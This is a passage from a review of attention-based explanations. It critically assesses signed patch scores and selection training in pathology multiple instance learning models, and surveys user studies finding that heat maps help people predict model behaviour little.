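| Explanation | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, both | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both |
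|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Plain attention | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Transformer, rollout | 81.6 | 51.9 | 81.5 | 61.7 |
| Additive model, attention | 82.1 | 53.4 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Additive model, patch scores | 76.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| Plain attention model, single patches | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| CAR-MIL, two attention maps | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

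On Four Bags, CAR-MIL averages 89.7 and plain attention 53.1, and the gap comes entirely from opposing digits. The two are level at finding supporting digits, where plain attention beats the additive patch scores by about ten points. Since the second column is an average, plain attention must have scored only about 19 on opposing digits, well below the random ranking's 32, while CAR-MIL scored about 93.

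Plain attention does so badly because it produces only a single map. Chraki and colleagues ranked opposing evidence by reversing the attention weights, so the digits with the least attention counted as the strongest opposition. But irrelevant digits also get little attention, and a digit that is evidence against a label may get a lot because it affects the model's output. No set of non-negative weights can mark supporting, irrelevant and opposing inputs separately. The comparison is therefore better evidence that explanations need signed scores than that ordinary training puts attention in the wrong place.

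Signed scores can be computed without retraining the model. Single, applied to the ordinary attention model, scored 87.7, only two points less than CAR-MIL. Relevance propagation scored 0.91 on the same task in Hense and colleagues' experiments, though with separately trained models. CAR-MIL has a clearer lead on Adjacent Pairs, where a digit's role depends on its neighbours. It also predicted more accurately there than plain attention (AUC 94.1 against 85.7), so its maps may be better partly because the model had learned the rule better.

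CAR-MIL was not trained on the roles of individual digits, so this test is fairer than one that repeats the training loss. Still, the counterfactual module was trained to find weights that make the correct label less likely, and the test scores it on marking digits that have the same effect. The ordinary attention layer was not trained to do this. The counterfactual map also plays no part in the finished model's prediction. It describes how the score would change under other weights, which is useful to know but is not a record of what the model combined.

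Chraki and colleagues removed patches from real breast cancer slides in order of importance. The model's confidence fell steadily with CAR-MIL but not with ordinary attention. However, they ranked patches by the difference between the two maps for CAR-MIL and by the raw weights for the ordinary model, so again only CAR-MIL had a signed score. On Camelyon16, where the positions of the tumours are known, CAR-MIL's factual map located them about as well as plain attention did, scoring 94.8 against 93.2. The same table shows that an accurate model can have a poor map. A transformer classified these slides almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9, but its rollout map scored only 28.2 for locating the tumours.

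### Training models to rely on selected patches

A pathologist may prefer a short list of patches that justify the diagnosis to a heat map that scores every patch. Li and Su set out three criteria for such a list in *GCE-MIL*. Two, sufficiency and necessity, correspond to the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores used for text. The third, recoverability, requires that replacing the model's graded selection with a yes-or-no list hardly changes the prediction. These models learn a gate πᵢ between 0 and 1 for each patch, but a user sees only the patches whose gates exceed a threshold. If many gates are near 0.5, the list describes a different input from the one the model used.

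GCE-MIL adds such gates to an existing slide model and trains the two together. It also compares each patch with eight phrases that describe tissue, such as "gland formation", and calculates how well the selected patches cover each phrase m:

coverage of m = 1 − (1 − π₁r₁ₘ) × … × (1 − πₙrₙₘ)

Here rᵢₘ is the strength of the match between patch i and the phrase. If two fully selected patches each match a phrase with strength 0.5, the phrase's coverage is 0.75, and a third such patch raises it only to 0.875, so each extra patch of the same kind adds less. Another part of the training loss penalises an average gate above 0.05.

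Across nine models and nine datasets, GCE-MIL raised the average F1 score by 0.024. A model given only the selected patches reached 0.722, compared with 0.640 when the patches were selected by attention. Removing the selected patches did two to four times more damage than before, and the gap between graded and yes-or-no selections shrank by a factor of four to seven.

These are mostly the properties the training encourages. The model learns to classify slides after the gates have suppressed most patches, which comes close to training for sufficiency. Gradually sharpening the gates makes them easier to convert into a list. The loss doesn't directly measure necessity, but we should still expect accuracy to fall sharply when the selected patches are removed, because the model has learned to do without the patches that remain.

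An experiment with the phrases gives better evidence that the selection has some connection with tissue types. Random or shuffled phrases helped little more than no phrases. Phrases specific to the disease increased the damage caused by removal from 0.210 to 0.290. This control resembles the random references and shuffled prototypes of the previous section, but here the meaningful version made a clear difference.

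ReaMIL, a system by Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, trains for sufficiency and necessity more directly. It makes three versions of each slide: the full slide, one that keeps only the selected patches and one that drops them. With p for the probability of the correct class, the main additional losses are

keep loss = classification loss on the kept patches + max(0, τ − p(kept))

drop loss = max(0, p(dropped) − β)

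The model's confidence should be at least τ when it is given only the selected patches, and at most β when it is given only the rest. Two further penalties discourage selecting many patches and selecting patches that are far apart.

To measure the result, Jung and colleagues reveal the patches to the model in order of selection score and count how many it takes for the model to give the correct class a probability of 0.90. This number, which they call the minimal sufficient K, averaged 8.2 patches for lung cancer, 16.0 for breast cancer and 7.2 for prostate cancer. A lung slide has about 6,000 patches, so 8.2 is about 0.14 per cent of the slide.

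This is almost exactly the property they trained the model for. A comparison with another ranking would show how much the training achieved, but they report the measure only for ReaMIL. Their reason is that the measure needs an explicit selector, but it needs only a ranking. One could order the original transformer's patches by rollout, relevance propagation or Single and count in the same way. "Minimal" is also too strong a word, because the count follows one ranking and a smaller set might exist outside it. Because the measure uses the correct class, on a misclassified slide it describes support for an answer the model did not give.

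The results for the dropped patches raise a more serious doubt. On lung slides, the average gate was 0.002, or about 12 patches out of 6,000. Without these, the probability of the correct class was 0.000. The task has only two classes, so removing a dozen patches from an adenocarcinoma slide made the model practically certain that it showed squamous cell carcinoma, although thousands of patches remained and many of them presumably still showed adenocarcinoma. The gate is faithful to the model, but the model is strange, because a loss that penalizes any support for the diagnosis from the remaining patches trains it to ignore the kind of duplicate evidence that Li and Su found in most breast slides.

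ReaMIL's accuracy did not fall on the test slides. The AUC for lung cancer rose from 0.969 to 0.983, though the extra training after the original model was finished may have contributed. The selection seems easy to disrupt. When Jung and colleagues left out the keep loss, the drop loss or the distance penalty, the average gate rose from 0.002 to at least 0.847, so the model kept nearly everything.

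Judging a short list of patches also requires specifying which prediction it should preserve. Some systems first filter a slide down to a pool of candidates and then choose the final patches from that pool. Suppose a model gives the full slide a probability of 0.90, the pool 0.60 and the final list 0.62. The list preserves the pool's prediction well but not the slide's. In *CHARTER*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared two filters in 15 combinations of task and model. One filter kept the 1,024 patches with the longest vectors, and the other kept 1,024 at random. A final list of 32 patches passed if it produced the same predicted class as the reference and the two probability distributions were within 0.05 of each other.

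In four of the 15 combinations, changing the reference from the full slide to the pool reversed which filter did better. Nine comparisons were too close to call under at least one reference, so only two clearly kept the same winner. For TP53 mutations, filtering by length moved the prediction that the final list was meant to explain by 0.16 to 0.23 on average, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random filtering. The researchers chose the final 32 patches at random to isolate the effect of the filter. When they used the models' own rankings instead, one of the reversals disappeared.

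### Testing whether attended patches differ from normal tissue

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, leave the attention layer unchanged and attach a significance test to the patches it highlights. They note that a patch may attract attention because of a staining artefact or some other peculiarity of the data. Their test compares each highlighted patch with similar patches from healthy tissue:

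1. Select a patch whose attention score exceeds a fixed threshold.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours in a separate collection of normal patches.
3. Choose the most central of these neighbours as the reference.
4. Test whether the patch and the reference differ by more than random noise.

An ordinary test would give misleading results because the data have already influenced the choice of both patches. If one examines 20 patches that contain only noise, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 per cent level is 64 per cent. Picking out that patch and testing it as if it had been chosen in advance would be an error. Selective inference corrects for this by calculating the p-value only over data that would have led to the same choices:

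p = P(distance at least as large as observed | same patch selected, same reference chosen)

The calculation also fixes the direction of the difference and everything else in the data, so only the distance varies. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the test then has the intended rate of false positives. Experiments with synthetic data and handwritten digits were consistent with the proof. The method also detected real differences more often than a simpler version that fixes more of the selection process than necessary.

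The null hypothesis is very strict, however. It states that the two patches would be identical without random noise of a known strength. Two pictures of healthy tissue would rarely meet this condition, since their cells are in different places. A significant result therefore means that the patch is not a noisy copy of its reference, which is a much weaker claim than that the patch is abnormal. The result also depends on how much variation the researcher counts as noise.

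The test also does not show whether the prediction relied on the patch. A tumour patch may differ sharply from healthy tissue without affecting the model's output, and the model may use a patch that looks normal. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, a high attention score does not imply a large share of the total weight, because the model squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 before applying softmax. No patch can therefore get more than e, or about 2.7, times the weight of another. In a slide of 1,000 patches, the most attended patch can have at most 0.27 per cent of the weight, compared with 0.1 per cent under mean pooling.

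## Whether people find these accounts clear

A person who looks at a heat map may find it sensible, trust the model more, or get better at predicting what the model will do. Only better predictions show that the person has learned something about the model. In many experiments on attention, researchers only asked people whether the weights looked reasonable. In the few where they asked people to predict a model's behaviour, they found that attention maps helped little or not at all.

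### Judging whether the weights look sensible

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, built a classifier that predicts how one person or group in a sentence feels about another, or about an event. Ordinary training often left the attention on unhelpful words, so they trained a second version to attend to the words annotators had marked as the reason for the label, such as "respect" in "I respect my collaborator". Crowd workers then compared heat maps for sentences that both versions had classified correctly. In about 700 ratings, the workers found the ordinary weights sensible 87.9 per cent of the time and the annotator-guided weights 93.3 per cent. They rated the guided weights better in 34.7 per cent of cases and the ordinary ones better in 18.0 per cent, with ties in the rest.

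The guided weights were still a poor indicator of what the model relied on. Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and identified the most influential one as the word whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then added up the weights of all the words that received more attention than that one. In the film review, B is the most influential word, so the sum includes A's weight of 0.6. With the guided weights, the sum averaged 0.688, and a reader checking words from the highest weight down would have to check about 17 words.

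Zhong and colleagues consider this worse than chance, which they put at 0.5, but that figure is right only if the weights are nearly equal. Suppose one word in a 20-word sentence has a weight of 0.81 and each of the others has about 0.01. The words ranked above a randomly chosen word then hold about 0.86 of the weight on average. The guided weights were clearly bad at locating the most influential word, but they may not have been worse than chance.

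The same training worked much better on a second collection, about who helps or harms whom, where the weight ahead of the most influential word fell from 0.78 to 0.10 for correct predictions. Annotators had marked an average of fewer than two words per sentence in this collection and more than four in the first. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer passages contained words the model did not need.

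Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to a model's prediction. For each of two tasks, they mixed 100 examples showing the original weights with 100 showing shuffled weights. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Task and weights | Words judged relevant | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original | 84 | 91 |
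| Film reviews, shuffled | 12 | 84 |
| bAbI questions, original | 98.5 | 98 |
| bAbI questions, shuffled | 22 | 24 |

The annotators agreed closely with one another and clearly found the original weights more sensible than the shuffled ones. But with the original weights, the model got 9 per cent of the film reviews wrong, and the annotators still judged the highlighted words relevant in half of the misclassified reviews.

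More recent evidence from language models also suggests that plausible explanations are not necessarily faithful. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient explanations in three models on e-SNLI. They measured faithfulness by each explanation's win rate against random words, and plausibility by its overlap with the words that people had marked. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, so explanations that agreed better with people were no more faithful. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the two properties are independent, which is a lot to infer from one task. The win rate for a single example, based on 50 random selections of a few words, is also noisy enough to hide a weak relationship. The result is still a good reason not to use agreement with annotators as a substitute for testing faithfulness.

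### Predicting what a model will do

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) used a model that answers questions about images. They asked 280 crowd workers to predict either whether the model would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer. Each worker saw 100 images with the same question, and some received feedback on the first 50.

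Without feedback or explanations, workers correctly predicted the model's success or failure 62.66 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 58.29 per cent they would have achieved by always expecting success. Feedback raised this by 13.09 percentage points, and raised their accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21.27 to 51.11 per cent. Attention maps of the image and the question, gradient-based heat maps and a chart of the model's confidence made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback.

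The experiment does not rule out a small benefit from the maps, but seeing the model's answers was far more useful. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining, whatever the image showed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that when they tried the tasks themselves, they easily saw patterns in the explanations that were not there.

A later experiment suggests why attention maps help so little. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether a transformer would answer questions about images correctly. Their predictions were right 57.18 per cent of the time without attention maps and 56.87 per cent with them. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the maps did this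 almost equally often for right and wrong answers. For instance, the model could attend to a dump truck and still call it a pickup. The average rank correlation between the maps and the places where people look was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong.

Ray and colleagues also trained a network to produce maps that resembled human attention. The maps' correlation with human attention rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, so they were more humanlike but still barely distinguished right answers from wrong. Adding a second map, of regions likely to cause errors, raised people's accuracy in judging the answers to about 60 per cent. In one version, people recognised 60.42 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 49.31, but only 59.53 per cent of the right ones, down from 64.02. Part of the improvement on wrong answers therefore came from people becoming more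 inclined to judge any answer wrong.

A map can be useful without being faithful, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights. Ray and colleagues describe an artificial map that highlights the centre of the image when a separate network predicts that the answer will be correct, and random places otherwise. It scored 14.51 on their measure of how well a map separates right answers from wrong ones, compared with 3.87 for the best real attention map.

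In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested trust and reliance with 180 people and a network that classifies birds. One of nine groups saw no explanations, and each of the others saw a different kind. They called trust justified if people expected the network to succeed on images it classified correctly and to fail on the others. They measured reliance by combining how often people did each.

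Trust and reliance in the five groups that saw heat maps did not differ significantly from those in the group without explanations. People did better with explanations that named concepts, such as stripes, or described what would have to change for the network to give another answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, average usefulness ratings were between 1.5 and 2.1 for the heat maps and between 6.1 and 7.4 for the other three kinds, but ratings of confidence and understandability did not differ significantly.

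The title is misleading, because none of the five heat maps showed attention weights. The network was an ordinary convolutional one, and the maps came from gradients, LIME, relevance propagation and similar methods. The experiment is evidence that people may learn little from heat maps in general, including those from methods that often do better than attention in tests of faithfulness.

### Attention maps in pathology

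*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies and finds that researchers mainly use explanations for visualisation, usually judging heat maps by eye and seldom testing them quantitatively. Innani and colleagues consider this practice useful for exploring and debugging a model but insufficient for clinical deployment or regulatory approval. They describe attention pooling as a common way to show where a model focuses, but not as a substitute for evaluating the explanation.

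High attention is easier to interpret on a slide that the model classifies as positive than on one it classifies as negative. Pathologists usually have to leave their diagnostic viewer to see the attention heat map. Each map covers a single slide, but a diagnosis may depend on several slides and the patient's history. Innani and colleagues call for studies of how pathologists use explanations at work. Without such studies, a pathologist's approval of a heat map is weak evidence that it improves diagnosis.

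Experts also disagree about whether clinical systems need explanations. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts who considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only recommended. Innani and colleagues themselves think explanations are not always required but contribute strongly to trust, especially during early adoption and in high-stakes decisions.

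### Prototypes and heat maps on the same task

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, contains the closest comparison of prototypes with heat maps. Four of the systems tested identify bird species. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, the first from gradients and the second by adding up evidence from small regions. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to prototypes, which are patches from training images.

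In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. The table gives percentages, and the last row covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

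| Participants' response | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Chose the right species from four | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Neither kind of explanation was better overall. Participants were best at telling right from wrong predictions with ProtoPNet, which had a gap of about 20 points, compared with 5 for Grad-CAM. In the four-way choice, Grad-CAM was clearly best when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

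The comparison also depends on how Kim and colleagues presented each method. Because the full explanations were too complicated, they hid most of ProtoPNet's scores and weights and asked participants to make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree. Even then, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the heat map studies.

The heat maps in *HIVE* did not come from attention weights either. Nobody seems to have compared how well people understand attention weights with how well they understand a learned reference set on the same task.

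Other user studies compare prototypes with weaker alternatives or with other prototypes:

- *ProtoTEx* classifies text and explains its decisions with training examples. *ProtoTEx* (2022) reports that people correctly predicted the model's decision in 50 per cent of cases with these examples and 43.3 per cent with random ones. But they could not make a prediction in 8 per cent of cases with the chosen examples and 23.3 per cent with random ones. If we leave out those cases, accuracy was about 54 per cent with the chosen examples and 56 per cent with random ones. The examples seem to have made people more willing to answer, not more accurate.
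- *This Looks Like Those* (2023) presents a model that illustrates each prototype with several image patches. Users reached 62.1 per cent accuracy with it and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, which was not significantly better than guessing. A single patch may leave people unsure whether the prototype stands for a colour, a shape or a texture.
- *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people who watched a simulated driving agent. Those who saw prototypes were better at anticipating its failures than those who saw no explanation, but they did not report higher overall confidence.

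People may like such explanations for other reasons. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) describes a large study in which users preferred whole training examples to heat maps for explaining image classification. That study measured preference, so it does not show that the examples helped anyone understand the model.

### Showing people part of a transport plan

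*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tests explanations taken from transport plans. Its classifier compares a photograph with similar training photographs instead of a learned reference set. It divides each photograph into 49 patches, computes a smoothed transport plan between the two sets of patches, and ranks the training photographs using only the five pairs of patches with the largest flows. It then assigns the most common class among the 20 best matches.

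People saw five photographs similar to an image, with matching pairs of patches marked, and decided whether the image's label was correct. Other groups saw pairs from a different matching method, similar photographs without marked patches, or no explanation. About 60 people tested each method on each of two image collections. Explanations with marked pairs helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than the other explanations did.

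This is good evidence that part of a transport plan can help people catch mistakes. The marked pairs are also the ones the classifier uses for its ranking, so they reflect its computation more faithfully than a picture added afterwards. But the complete plan has 2,401 entries, and in early trials, showing even nine pairs made the pictures too crowded to interpret. The participants were a selected group, because they first had to get every practice question right. No group saw attention weights, so the experiment does not show that transport plans are clearer than attention.

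### Naming a prototype and understanding a prediction

A pathologist could name the kinds of tissue that PANTHER's prototypes represent, and these names make an explanation easier to discuss. But to understand a prediction, a person also has to know why the model matched an input to a prototype and how that match changed the answer.

In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar the matched parts of the photographs were. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the participants' ratings and the model's similarity scores was only 0.06. A person may recognise a prototype as a red wing and still be unable to tell which other wings the model will score as similar.

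Participants understood the model's general procedure, answering 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but their judgements of ProtoTree's predictions were not significantly better than chance.

A reader who knows every name and match may still misjudge how a match changed the answer. In the film review, few readers would guess that deleting "dull" changes the score pooled at "praise". A user study could test for such mistakes by showing people the names and matches and asking them to predict the score after a deletion.
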